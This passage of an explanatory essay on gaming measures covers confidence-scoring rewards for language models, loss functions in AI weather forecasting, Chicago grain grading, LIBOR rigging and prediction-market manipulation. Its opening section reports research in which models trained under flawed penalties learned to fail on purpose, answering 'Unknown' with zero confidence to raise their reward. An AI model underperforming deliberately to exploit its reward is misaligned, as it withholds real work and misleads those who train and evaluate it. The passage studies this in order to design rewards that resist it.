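| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model stopped giving correct answers. With twice the penalty, accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell more on the hard questions (54%) than on the easy ones (16%), as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The logarithmic penalty did more damage, which also fits the theory, because giving up then has a higher expected reward than trying to answer any question with a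 chance of success below about 65%.

The BigMath result fits this pattern less well. The model got only about a third of the hard questions right, so the doubled penalty gave it a clear incentive to give up on them, yet it barely lost any accuracy. One plausible reason is that it answered most of the other BigMath questions correctly, so giving up on every question would have lost it a lot of reward, and training never found the more selective strategy. Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears in practice. Training on a flawed reward evidently doesn't always produce the exploit, so its absence on one dataset is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

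### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues call a reward for answers and confidence "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- greater confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one
- stating the true chance of success earns the highest expected reward
- the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of success

The first two concern the confidence report, and the third rules out failing on purpose. For rewards that meet the first two, the third only requires that a correct answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. This is enough because an honest model's gain from a slightly higher chance of success is the difference between what a correct and a wrong answer earn at its current confidence, and that difference grows with confidence.

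With the Brier penalty at its normal weight, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer given with zero confidence, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly. If the weight is doubled, the correct answer earns −1 while the wrong one still earns 0. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough to offset it. Damani and colleagues had warned about this, and their proof covers only scoring rules with bounded penalties. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the logarithmic penalty a small weight and keeping confidence from getting too close to zero or one. Tan and colleagues found no sign of the exploit when they cut the weight to about a fifth.

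Damani's reward only just passes, because the expected reward, c², is almost flat when the model's chance of success, c, is close to zero. Raising c from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term.

Training with rewards that met the conditions generally produced accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. One exception, which combined features of the Brier and logarithmic rules, lost between 30% and 43% of its accuracy on DeepMath-103K. The conditions guarantee that better answers receive higher rewards, but training may still fail to find those answers.

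Non-hackable rewards can still lead to different kinds of error. Two such rewards can both be highest at the true probability but fall at different rates on each side of it. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, rewards that penalised slight overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models. A perfect optimiser would state the true probability under either reward, but a real model only gets close, and the shape of the reward influences where it ends up.

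Training on a scoring rule assumes that the grader can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A program that checks mathematical proofs is the strictest grader of this kind. Weather forecasting avoids the problem of deliberate failure because an AI model can't cause a storm by predicting one.

### Why squared error blurs the weather map

Most of the first successful AI weather models were trained to minimise the squared difference between a forecast map and the map of what happened. Their average errors matched or beat those of the best physics-based systems, but their maps were too smooth. For example, GraphCast, released in 2023, made the winter storm Eunice too weak and too spread out when forecasting it three and a half days ahead.

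Squared error can favour a forecast that averages the possible outcomes, even when that average can't occur. Suppose a storm with winds of 100 km/h will hit one of two towns, each equally likely, and leave the other calm. A forecast that sends the full storm to one town is exactly right half the time. The other half of the time it is wrong by 100 km/h in both towns, for a total squared error of 100² + 100² = 20,000, so its average error is 10,000. A forecast of 50 km/h in both towns always has an error of 50² + 50² = 5,000. That is half the average error of the first forecast, although neither town can have 50 km/h winds.

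Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general formula. Measure the weather as a departure from its average, scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. If a forecast has standard deviation σ and its correlation with the truth is ρ, its expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ.

If the weather's variance is scaled to 1, the mean squared error of an unbiased forecast with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the weather is lowest at σ = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 1.0, and halving that variation reduces the error to 0.75. Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so their correlation is lower and training flattens them more, which blurs the forecast map.

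The developers chose a scoring rule that is proper for the mean, and the system learned to forecast the mean. The average of all the storms that might happen doesn't look like a real storm, so a forecast can score very well and still be useless to someone who needs to know how strong the wind could get.

Subich and colleagues changed the formula so that it penalises wrong amplitude and poor correlation separately. For forecasts that vary no more than the real weather, the new error is (1 − σ)² + 2(1 − ρ), where σ is the forecast's amplitude relative to the real weather's and ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a half-strength forecast scores 1.25 and a full-strength one scores 1.0, so blurring no longer lowers the error. They applied this formula separately to features of each size and gave GraphCast a relatively short round of further training. The smallest features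 it could represent realistically shrank from about 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength improved.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Even a sharper single map doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, so weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one way the weather could develop. The standard proper score for an ensemble at one place is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It equals the average distance between the ensemble's members and the actual value, minus half the average distance between pairs of members.

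Subtracting half the average distance between members rewards spread and keeps the members from gathering in the middle. In either of the two towns, the wind will be 100 or 0 with equal probability. If every member says 50, the average distance to the truth is 50 and there is no spread to subtract, so the score is 50. If each member independently says 100 or 0 with equal probability, the average distance to the truth is still 50, but pairs of members also differ by 50 on average. Subtracting half of that gives a better score of 25. Spreading the members more than the evidence supports would increase their average distance to the truth by more than the extra amount subtracted. The ensemble with the best expected score therefore matches the real uncertainty.

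CRPS is computed separately for each town, so it doesn't penalise errors in how the towns' weather is related. In the example, exactly one of the two towns gets the storm. An ensemble whose members toss a separate coin for each town has the same CRPS in both towns as one whose members always place the storm in exactly one, even though half of the first ensemble's members show two storms or none.

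Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, used simple waves to show that a CRPS calculated at each point and averaged can miss errors in spatial structure. The true pattern and the forecasts were waves of equal height in random positions, and the score was the same whether or not the forecast waves had the right length. An AI model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, trained on a CRPS of this kind, had the corresponding fault of producing maps with too much small-scale variation, whereas training on squared error produces blurred maps.

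To fix this, they split each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and scored the two separately. The forecasts were just as accurate by the usual measures, and their small-scale patterns became more realistic. The Centre now uses this approach in its operational AI ensemble.

A version of the CRPS that corrects for the number of members in a small ensemble has a loophole. If all but one of the members match the observed value exactly, the last can take any value without worsening the score. With an observed temperature of 20°C and two members at 20°C and 45°C, the average distance to the truth is 12.5 and half the distance between the members is also 12.5, so the score is a perfect zero. The developers closed the loophole by mixing in a little of the uncorrected score.

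The energy score treats all the points on a map as a single object, so in theory only an ensemble with the right patterns can achieve the best expected score. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compared it with eleven other training scores and found that, like the ordinary CRPS, it constrained small-scale variation poorly. Scores that dealt with different scales explicitly did much better, and the weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as how the score separated them.

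Proper scoring rules have a second limit. A score for the whole map covers small-scale patterns in principle, but errors in those patterns change the score so little that training hardly corrects them. The experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, and Lang and colleagues note that larger models trained for longer might narrow the difference.

### Forecasting record heat

Models that learn from past weather may struggle to predict heat beyond anything in the local record. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models predicted such heat less well than physics-based models did. But the study mainly tested AI models trained on squared error to produce a single forecast, and it compared them with a single run of a physics model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this compares an average,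 the AI forecast, with one possible outcome, the physics run, and an average will naturally fall short of the extremes.

In ensemble forecasts of air temperature over land for 2022, the Brier penalty for predicting record heat three days ahead was 24% lower for the AI model WeatherNext2 than for the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, and 21% lower for another AI model, WeatherGen. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble lowered its penalty by only 14%. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2.

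WeatherNext2 was trained on the CRPS, so its results are good evidence that training on a proper score for the whole range of outcomes can preserve the extremes that squared error averages away. WeatherGen instead learned to turn random noise into realistic weather, so training on a probability score isn't the only way to preserve them. The evidence covers only one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to rarer events such as tropical cyclones or extreme rain.

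The comparison also depends on which record of the weather is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational estimate of global conditions, which contained 795,818 record-breaking cases. ERA5, the Centre's reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and at some hours they predicted records less well than the physics-based ensemble. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, though by less than against the operational estimate. WeatherNext2's Brier penalty for records was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% lower at three and a half days.

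An earlier AI model trained on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern. It beat the physics-based ensemble when forecasts were scored against ERA5 and lost when they were scored against the operational estimate. The scores reward agreement with whichever dataset is used as the truth, including its mistakes. If that dataset makes a mountain valley two degrees too cold, the forecast that scores best will also be two degrees too cold there.

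## Why are the prices of standardised goods hard to distort?

The price of a standardised good such as wheat or tin usually reflects how scarce the good is, even when traders bluff, because anyone who pushes the price too far has to trade at a loss with everyone who notices. Unlike auctions and scoring rules, this protection doesn't depend on a formula designed to reward honesty. It fails when too little of the good can reach the market in time.

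### What a price measures

Hayek (1945) gives the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises, and manufacturers who know nothing about the cause use less tin or switch to a substitute. The price is a proxy for scarcity, meaning what other buyers would give up to get one more unit. Hayek did not think these adjustments were perfect, but he thought it remarkable that tens of thousands of people would use less tin without anyone ordering them to.

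A price leaves out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling. If smoke from a smelter makes the neighbours ill, the price of tin won't reflect their illness unless a law makes the smelter pay for it (pollution permits are one attempt). It also reflects demand only from buyers with money, so a famine among people who can't afford wheat may hardly move the wheat price. The claim that prices resist gaming is therefore only about how well they track scarcity among people who can pay.

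### What it costs to hold a price up

Suppose wheat sells for $1.00 a bushel in every town of a region, and moving a bushel between towns costs 2 cents. A trader wants to hold the price in one town at $1.05. Because all bushels are interchangeable, merchants elsewhere can ship wheat in and earn 3 cents a bushel more than they would at home. This is arbitrage, buying a good where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. The trader has to buy everything the merchants bring, because unsold wheat would push the price back down. If 200,000 bushels arrive each day, after ten days the trader owns 2 million bushels and has spent $2.1 million.

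When the buying stops, the town has far more wheat than it needs. The price drops to 98 cents, at which point it pays to ship the surplus out again. The trader loses 7 cents a bushel, or $140,000, of which $60,000 goes to the merchants and $80,000 to moving wheat in and out. The merchants didn't need to know that anyone was manipulating the price.

A trader might accept that loss if the higher price earned more elsewhere, for example on contracts that pay out according to the town's wheat price. A rise of 5 cents earns $140,000 on contracts for 2.8 million bushels, which covers the loss, and the scheme makes money if the trader holds contracts for more than that. If the payout depends on the price on a single day, the trader needs to buy for only one day. The loss is then $14,000, and contracts for 280,000 bushels cover it. A price is therefore hardest to distort when the amount of the good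 that can reach the market is large compared with the bets that depend on its price.

Small distortions are harder to prevent. Outside wheat arrives only once the price passes $1.02, because below that the cost of shipping would cancel the profit. Above $1.02, if arrivals grow in proportion to the distortion, the loss from distorting the price grows roughly with the square of the distortion, while the gain on the contracts grows only in proportion to it. Anyone holding such contracts therefore has a reason to move the price a little, much as a weak outside motive shifts a forecast slightly under Brier's rule.

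Arbitrage also requires traders to know the prices in other markets. Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), a history of Chicago's trade with its hinterland, describes how prices in distant markets began to move together after the telegraph reached the city in 1848. If a shortage pushed up the price of wheat in one place, buyers soon learned where it was cheaper and bought it there instead.

### How Chicago made wheat interchangeable

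Bushels from different farms differ, so somebody has to decide which ones count as the same. That decision is a measure that people can game.

Chicago's early market hardly measured quality. In 1852 a farm newspaper reported that four farmers had brought in sprouted wheat, dirty wheat, good wheat deliberately mixed with dirt and chaff, and clean, top-quality wheat. All four received between 47 and 50 cents a bushel. Farmers had little reason to clean their grain, and after prices collapsed in 1857 many added oats, rye or chaff to make it heavier. Chicago wheat got such a bad name that merchants passed it off in New York as "Milwaukee Club", the best grade from Wisconsin. They appeared to be selling four times as much Milwaukee Club as Wisconsin farmers had grown.

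Chicago's grain elevators, tall warehouses that lifted grain on steam-powered belts, cost least to run when they stored many owners' grain in one bin. The Chicago Board of Trade, an association of merchants, made this possible by defining grades. An owner who deposited wheat got a receipt for the same quantity of the same grade, and could sell the receipt without moving the wheat. By 1860 there were ten grades of wheat. No. 1 spring wheat had to weigh more than 59 pounds a bushel and No. 2 at least 56, and anything lighter was graded "Rejected".

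Cronon shows how an elevator operator could profit from these boundaries. Mixing 1,000 bushels of No. 2 wheat weighing 59 pounds a bushel with 1,000 bushels of Rejected wheat weighing 55 pounds produces 2,000 bushels that weigh 57 pounds each, all of it No. 2. If the two grades differ in price by 10 cents a bushel, the operator earns $100. Mixing the same No. 2 wheat with 3,000 bushels of Rejected wheat would earn $300, since the blend would weigh exactly 56 pounds a bushel, the minimum for No. 2. Every bushel would still meet the written standard, but buyers of No. 2 would get the worst wheat the grade allowed.

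Adding grades leaves less variation to exploit within each grade, but it creates more boundaries to dispute. At the 56-pound boundary, a difference of an ounce could change the price of a farmer's wheat by 10 cents a bushel or more.

Inspection was the main remedy. The Board appointed an inspector in 1857 and had a team of them by 1860. Most of the Board's members both bought and sold, so as a group they had nothing to gain from grading too high or too low. The elevator operators did have something to gain from misgrading. They also knew exactly how much grain the city held, which helped them speculate, and some issued receipts for grain that didn't exist.

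An Illinois law of 1867 failed to stop these abuses because it relied on private lawsuits, which nobody in the trade dared to bring. The state constitution of 1870 banned mixing grades without permission and made Chicago's elevators publish their stocks every week. In January 1871 the Board suspended its own chief inspector for passing a mixture of No. 3 oats and Rejected barley as No. 2 oats, and the state took over inspection that year. By 1874 merchants in New York, Baltimore and Montreal accepted Chicago's grades without dispute. Wheat still varied within each grade, and farmers still argued about individual shipments, but the new rules made it much harder for elevator operators to exploit the variation.

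### Two ways to measure an interest rate

Traders at large banks rigged the world's most important benchmark interest rate for years, even though interest rates ought to be among the hardest prices to distort. An interest rate is the price of borrowing money, and dollars are interchangeable.

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another for short periods without collateral. Each day a panel of banks reported their own borrowing rates, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that contracts worth $200 trillion depended on LIBOR. A bank didn't have to borrow at the rate it reported, so a false report cost it nothing unless somebody caught it.

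Suppose eight reports remain after the administrator discards the extremes. A bank that lowers its report by 0.04 percentage points, and stays among the eight, lowers the average by 0.005 points. On three-month contracts worth $100 billion, that changes the payments by about $1.25 million. In an email from December 2006, a trader in New York told the person who submitted the bank's rate that the desk "would like setting to be as low as possible". Banks had a second motive during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when reporting a low rate made them look healthier.

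Barclays became the first bank to settle with regulators over LIBOR, in June 2012. By February 2017, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission alone had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR and other benchmarks, including Euribor and foreign exchange rates. Few banks wanted to keep submitting estimates, and the main dollar versions of LIBOR ended in June 2023. Clarus' *RFR adoption in major currency rates ETD* records that the Chicago exchange CME had by then converted its Eurodollar futures, which paid out according to dollar LIBOR, to the replacement rate.

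The replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is computed from actual repo loans, in which one party borrows cash overnight and hands over US Treasury securities as collateral. The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* (2026) defines SOFR as the volume-weighted median rate on these loans, so half the money is lent at or below the published rate and half at or above it. Between early February and mid-March 2026, these loans totalled between $3.1 trillion and $3.4 trillion a day.

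On 13 March 2026, SOFR was 3.65%, and a quarter of the $3.16 trillion in lending was at 3.71% or more. To raise the median to 3.71% while everyone else's loans stayed the same, a manipulator would have to borrow roughly another $1.6 trillion at 3.71% or above. Paying an extra 0.06 percentage points on that sum for one night would cost only about $2.6 million, but the manipulator would also need $1.6 trillion of Treasury securities as collateral. The scheme would make money only if the manipulator's contracts tied to that night's rate covered more than $1.6 trillion. In practice, other lenders would start asking for higher rates once they saw such heavy borrowing, so a smaller sum might be enough, but it would still be enormous.

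SOFR does jump, especially at the end of a quarter. It reached 4.24% on 30 September 2025 and was back at 4.18% three days later, according to MNI's *SOFR Continues Downtick From Month-/Quarter-End*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) explains that banks tend to cut their repo business on these dates to strengthen their balance sheets for regulatory purposes, so borrowers must look elsewhere or pay more. If the banks do this to look safer on the reporting date, they are gaming a different measure, and SOFR accurately reflects the resulting shortage of cash.

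Large sales of government debt have a similar effect, because buyers need cash to pay for the new securities. On 30 November 2026, SOFR was 4.03%, just above the Federal Reserve's target range of 3.75% to 4.00% for overnight rates, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026). *Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025* (Cloud Y, 2026) links the rise to a Treasury settlement and reports that firms borrowed $41.7 billion that day from the Fed's standing facility, which lends cash against securities. That lending helps limit jumps in the rate. The worst jump came on 17 September 2019, when the overnight repo rate hit 5.25%, according to *SOFR futures volumes surge as overnight repo rates spike*.

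Many contracts use an average of SOFR over weeks or months, which dampens these jumps. A one-night rise of 0.2 percentage points adds only about 0.002 points to a 90-day average.

A more basic limitation is that SOFR measures something different from LIBOR. Treasury securities protect the lender, so the rate barely reflects how likely banks are to fail. In a banking crisis, a bank's own borrowing costs could soar while SOFR stayed flat or even fell. There were too few real loans to measure what LIBOR was supposed to estimate, and regulators got a benchmark that is much harder to rig partly by no longer trying to measure it.

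### Choosing weights for a benchmark

Even a benchmark built on real trades can be cheap to distort if it gives small trades too much weight. Duffie and Dworczak cite oil traders who reportedly sold a small amount at a loss to drive down a published price, then bought whole shiploads at the lower price.

In their model, an administrator estimates the true value of an asset from n trades. Each trade counts with a weight f(s) that depends only on its size s, and the weights add up to 1 on average. A trader has a stake R, meaning the amount they gain for each unit by which the benchmark moves in their favour. If the trader makes a trade of size s at a price distorted by z, the benchmark moves by f(s)z and the trader gains Rf(s)z. The distortion costs γsz, where γ is 1 if the trader only overpays and higher if there is also a risk of punishment. The size of the distortion cancels out, so manipulation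 pays whenever

Rf(s) > γs

for some size of trade.

One of their examples has ten trades, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, γ = 1 and a maximum stake of 5. The table shows what a trader with that stake pays and gains by distorting a price by one unit.

| Size of trade | Cost | Gain if all trades have equal weight (0.1) | Gain if weight is proportional to size (s/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
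| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If nobody manipulated the benchmark, equal weights would make it most accurate, because small trades in the model are as informative as large ones. But equal weights let a trader gain 0.5 from a tiny trade that costs almost nothing. With weights proportional to trade size, the gain never exceeds the cost.

To deter a trader with stake R completely, the weight f(s) on a trade of size s must be no more than γs/R at every size. The weights of all n trades must also add up to 1 on average, which is possible only if R is no larger than γ times the expected total volume of trading. When γ is 1, complete deterrence requires that the largest stake in the benchmark not exceed the expected volume traded in the market behind it. LIBOR fell far short of this condition, because the market for loans between banks was tiny compared with the contracts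 that depended on the rate. Fines raise γ, which makes it possible to deter traders with larger stakes.

Deterring all manipulation isn't always best, even where it is possible. In the example, it requires weights of exactly s/5, which give the benchmark an average squared error of about 0.167. If the weights instead rise as s/4 for smaller trades and stay flat for larger ones, a fifth of the traders have stakes big enough to make manipulation worthwhile, but the error falls to about 0.160. The more even weights make better use of the honest trades, and this gain outweighs the noise from the dishonest ones. In general, Duffie and Dworczak find that the best weights start near zero, rise with size and then level off. Giving very large trades still more weight would mostly increase the influence of traders with the biggest stakes.

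If the weight given to a trade levels off as its size grows, and the administrator can't tell who made each trade, a trader can gain total weight by splitting one large order into several smaller ones. Splitting doesn't change the total when weights are proportional to size. Duffie and Dworczak prove that the best choice in this case is the volume-weighted average price, which many futures exchanges already use. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), adds that only one weighting of this linear kind withstands a certain form of collusion between traders.

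The theory covers averages, so it doesn't directly apply to SOFR, which is a median. A median isn't affected by how extreme a distorted price is, so one loan at 10% moves it no further than an equally large loan slightly above the current rate. Duffie and Dworczak acknowledge evidence that medians reduce the incentive to manipulate, but say nobody knows how accurate a median would be in a setting like theirs, where traders choose their trades strategically.

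### When one side owns the supply

All these protections assume that other people can bring more of the good to market. In a corner, somebody buys up so much of the deliverable supply that they can't. (A squeeze is a milder version, in which the holder exploits a shortage without owning nearly everything.)

Corners usually involve futures, which are contracts to deliver a fixed quantity of a given grade by a set date at an agreed price. Many sellers don't own the goods and expect either to buy them for less before that date or to settle the difference in cash. If a buyer insists on delivery and also owns the available stock, these sellers have to buy the goods from the same person they must deliver them to.

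Cronon describes a corner in Chicago in June 1868. A group led by John Lyon and Angus Smith bought contracts for nearly a million bushels of No. 2 spring wheat, due on 30 June, and kept wheat off the market. On the last day the price in Chicago was $2.20 a bushel, 20 cents higher than in New York. Moving wheat to New York cost at least 40 cents a bushel, so wheat should have been at least that much cheaper in Chicago. The corner had therefore raised the Chicago price by at least 60 cents. Five minutes after the contracts expired, sellers were offering the same wheat at $1.85 and nobody wanted it. The group made nearly $220,000 before it had to dispose of its grain.

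Arbitrage failed because only wheat of one grade, delivered in one city by one deadline, could satisfy the contracts. Before the deadline, No. 2 wheat sold for more than the better No. 1, so desperate sellers bought No. 1 and had it graded down to No. 2. In July, traders afraid of another corner shipped wheat from Wisconsin to Chicago, although the city already had plenty.

In October the Board of Trade agreed that a panel could break a corner by letting trapped sellers deliver other grades. This was a sensible remedy because it increased the supply sellers could use to meet their contracts, but the directors were reluctant to use it and corners continued for decades. Cronon argues that the Board couldn't remove the cause without giving up its grades, because the boundaries that made wheat interchangeable within a grade also made the supply of each grade small enough to corner.

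The best-known modern case involved silver. During 1979 the Texas oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt and their Saudi partners built up well over 100 million ounces in metal and futures, and took delivery of silver where most traders would have settled in cash. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to almost $50 in January 1980. Economists still dispute how much of the rise the Hunts caused, because inflation and political turmoil were also driving up gold. In 1988 a New York jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the market.

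High prices drew in new sellers, as in the wheat example. Families sold their cutlery and old coins, but the exchanges accepted only refined bars, and refiners couldn't melt the scrap fast enough. In January the main exchange in New York limited the size of positions and then allowed traders only to close existing ones. The Hunts had borrowed heavily against their silver and couldn't meet demands for more cash as the price fell. By 27 March an ounce cost less than $11.

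## What happens when traders try to move a price on purpose?

Traders who push a price away from what others think it should be usually lose money, and in busy markets the price soon recovers. This protection weakens when other traders mistake the push for news, or when the push comes too late for anyone to correct it before the bets pay out. The best evidence comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and researchers can push prices themselves.

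### Why a manipulator can make a price more accurate

A typical prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely can buy it and expect to gain 10 cents, so people commonly read the price as a 60% probability. At settlement, the operator checks what happened and sets the payout.

Nobody can corner these contracts the way Lyon and Smith cornered Chicago wheat, because the supply has no limit. Anyone who sets aside $1 can create a new pair, one contract that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't.

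Suppose a political campaign wants its candidate to look strong and buys contracts until the price rises from 60 to 75 cents. Anyone who still thinks the candidate has a 60% chance of winning can sell at 75 cents and expect to gain 15 cents per contract. The campaign bears the loss, as did the trader who held up the price of wheat.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that such losses can improve the price. They added a manipulator to a model in the style of the economist Albert Kyle, where a dealer sets the price after seeing everyone's combined orders but not who sent them. An informed trader can hide among people who trade for other reasons, and profits at their expense. In Kyle's original version, the informed trader's expected profit is

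½ × σᵥ × σᵤ,

where σᵥ is the uncertainty about what the contract is worth and σᵤ is the typical size of the uninformed orders. With 10 cents of uncertainty and uninformed orders of about 1,000 contracts, the profit is $50. If manipulators raise the uninformed orders to 3,000 contracts, it is $150. If it takes $100 of research to work out the true odds, only the second market will attract someone to do it. The extra noise does no harm by itself in Kyle's model, because the informed trader places proportionally larger orders.

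Hanson and Oprea found that if other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate on average, because it makes being informed more profitable.

In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues against the worry that fossil fuel companies would distort a market in climate forecasts. He grants that any single purchase raises the price if nobody knows the buyer's motive. But he argues that traders who expect such purchases will join the market to profit from them, which should make prices more accurate on average. Because other traders can't tell an honest insider's trade from a manipulator's, the insider's trade also moves the price less.

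All this assumes that somebody can find out the true odds, has enough money to bet on them, and has time to do so before settlement.

### Attacks that faded

Early tests mostly supported Hanson and Oprea. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, each trader had part of the information needed to work out an asset's value. Some traders also earned a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew this and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect.

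Those manipulators still bore their own trading losses. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed that restraint. Eight traders bet on whether an event would be "black" or "white", and each got a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. If six hints pointed to black and two to white, black was 94% likely. Separate forecasters watched the market and invested according to what they thought it showed. The manipulators knew the true answer, had plenty of money, and earned more the more the forecasters invested in the wrong colour, regardless of their own gains or losses in the market.

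These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine the hints and misled the forecasters. They mainly distorted the prices of completed trades, while offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version and deliberately favoured the manipulators. Their result shows that attackers who don't care about losses can overwhelm traders with limited money, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory.

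In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, then cancelled them before the race, to test how real gamblers would react. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money towards the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero. Some gamblers seem to have treated the bets as information while others did not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out.

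*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines two attacks on contracts for George W. Bush's re-election at TradeSports, an online exchange that handled more than $15 million of bets on the 2004 race. In September, an attack lowered the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped. On 15 October, a single investor's sales drove the price from 54 to 10 within minutes, but the effect was no longer statistically detectable five minutes after the attack began.

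The October attacker invested about $20,000 and would have lost over a tenth of it by buying the contracts back immediately. The price recovered almost at once, but *The Wall Street Journal* covered the episode. If the attacker wanted publicity, the attack was much cheaper than a full-page advertisement in that newspaper, which would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York from 1880 to 1944. In 1916 gamblers there bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and newspapers often accused them of trying to make their candidates look stronger. Prices moved after the alleged manipulation but returned close to their earlier levels within days. In 2000 Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets worth about 2% of all trading on the Iowa Electronic Markets, and prices typically recovered within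 hours.

Historical cases are limited as evidence because nobody knows what the price would have been without the attack. The Iowa experiment avoided this problem but covered only two closely related markets.

### Pushing prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where users create markets on almost anything. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bet enough to lower it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone.

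The average gap between the raised and lowered markets was therefore 10 points at the start. It fell to about 7.5 points after 7 days (roughly 75% of the push), 6.9 after 30 days (69%) and 5.6 after 60 days (56%). Among markets that still had no result after 60 days, 59% of the push remained.

One reason prices don't recover fully is that traders learn from them. In a simulation by Rasooly and Rozzi, a trader who sees the price p and has a private estimate π ends up believing

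λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ measures how much they trust the market. If everyone has λ = 1, they all adopt the new price and nothing pulls it back. Even with λ = 0, a market of 11 traders whose estimates ranged evenly from 0% to 100% undid only about 40% of a 5-point push. The traders had limited money and disliked risk, so they didn't bet enough to restore the old price.

The rewards for correcting these markets were also tiny. Users bet with a play currency called mana, which they could turn into charity donations at 100 mana to the dollar. The experiment left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by 5 points. In a market of the size the researchers simulated, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 mana. Someone certain that 50% was right could move the price back for an expected profit of about 5 mana, or 5 cents for charity. Few people would do much research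 for that, although some users also care about their place on the leaderboard.

Markets that already had some activity recovered best.

| Feature of the market | Share of the push left after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| The same question was on the forecasting platform Metaculus | 53% | 77% |
| At least the median number of traders | 67% | 83% |
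| At least the median number of comments | 69% | 84% |

A Metaculus forecast gives traders another estimate to consider. But markets on Metaculus may differ in other ways, and the gap between 53% and 77% could be due to chance.

Manifold later opened markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by 4 points in 110 of them. Prices again recovered only partly over the six days with complete data. Among markets with recent trading, the recovery was about as large as with mana. These pushes cost only $15.72 on average, so correcting one would typically have earned less than a dollar, which makes the result weak evidence that real money makes little difference.

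Hanson and Oprea's argument is about markets where traders expect manipulators and can make money by opposing them, so the experiment doesn't refute it. Nobody on Manifold had reason to expect a stranger to spend a dollar or two moving prices at random. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push might last even longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and look more convincing. The quick recoveries on TradeSports are evidence against this, but a drop of 44 points in a few minutes is far more suspicious than one of 5.

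### Moving Bitcoin to win a bet

In all these cases, the manipulators could change a contract's price but not its payout. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket, a large prediction market, opened trading in a series of contracts whose payouts traders could change. Each contract paid $1 if Bitcoin was worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and a new one began every five minutes.

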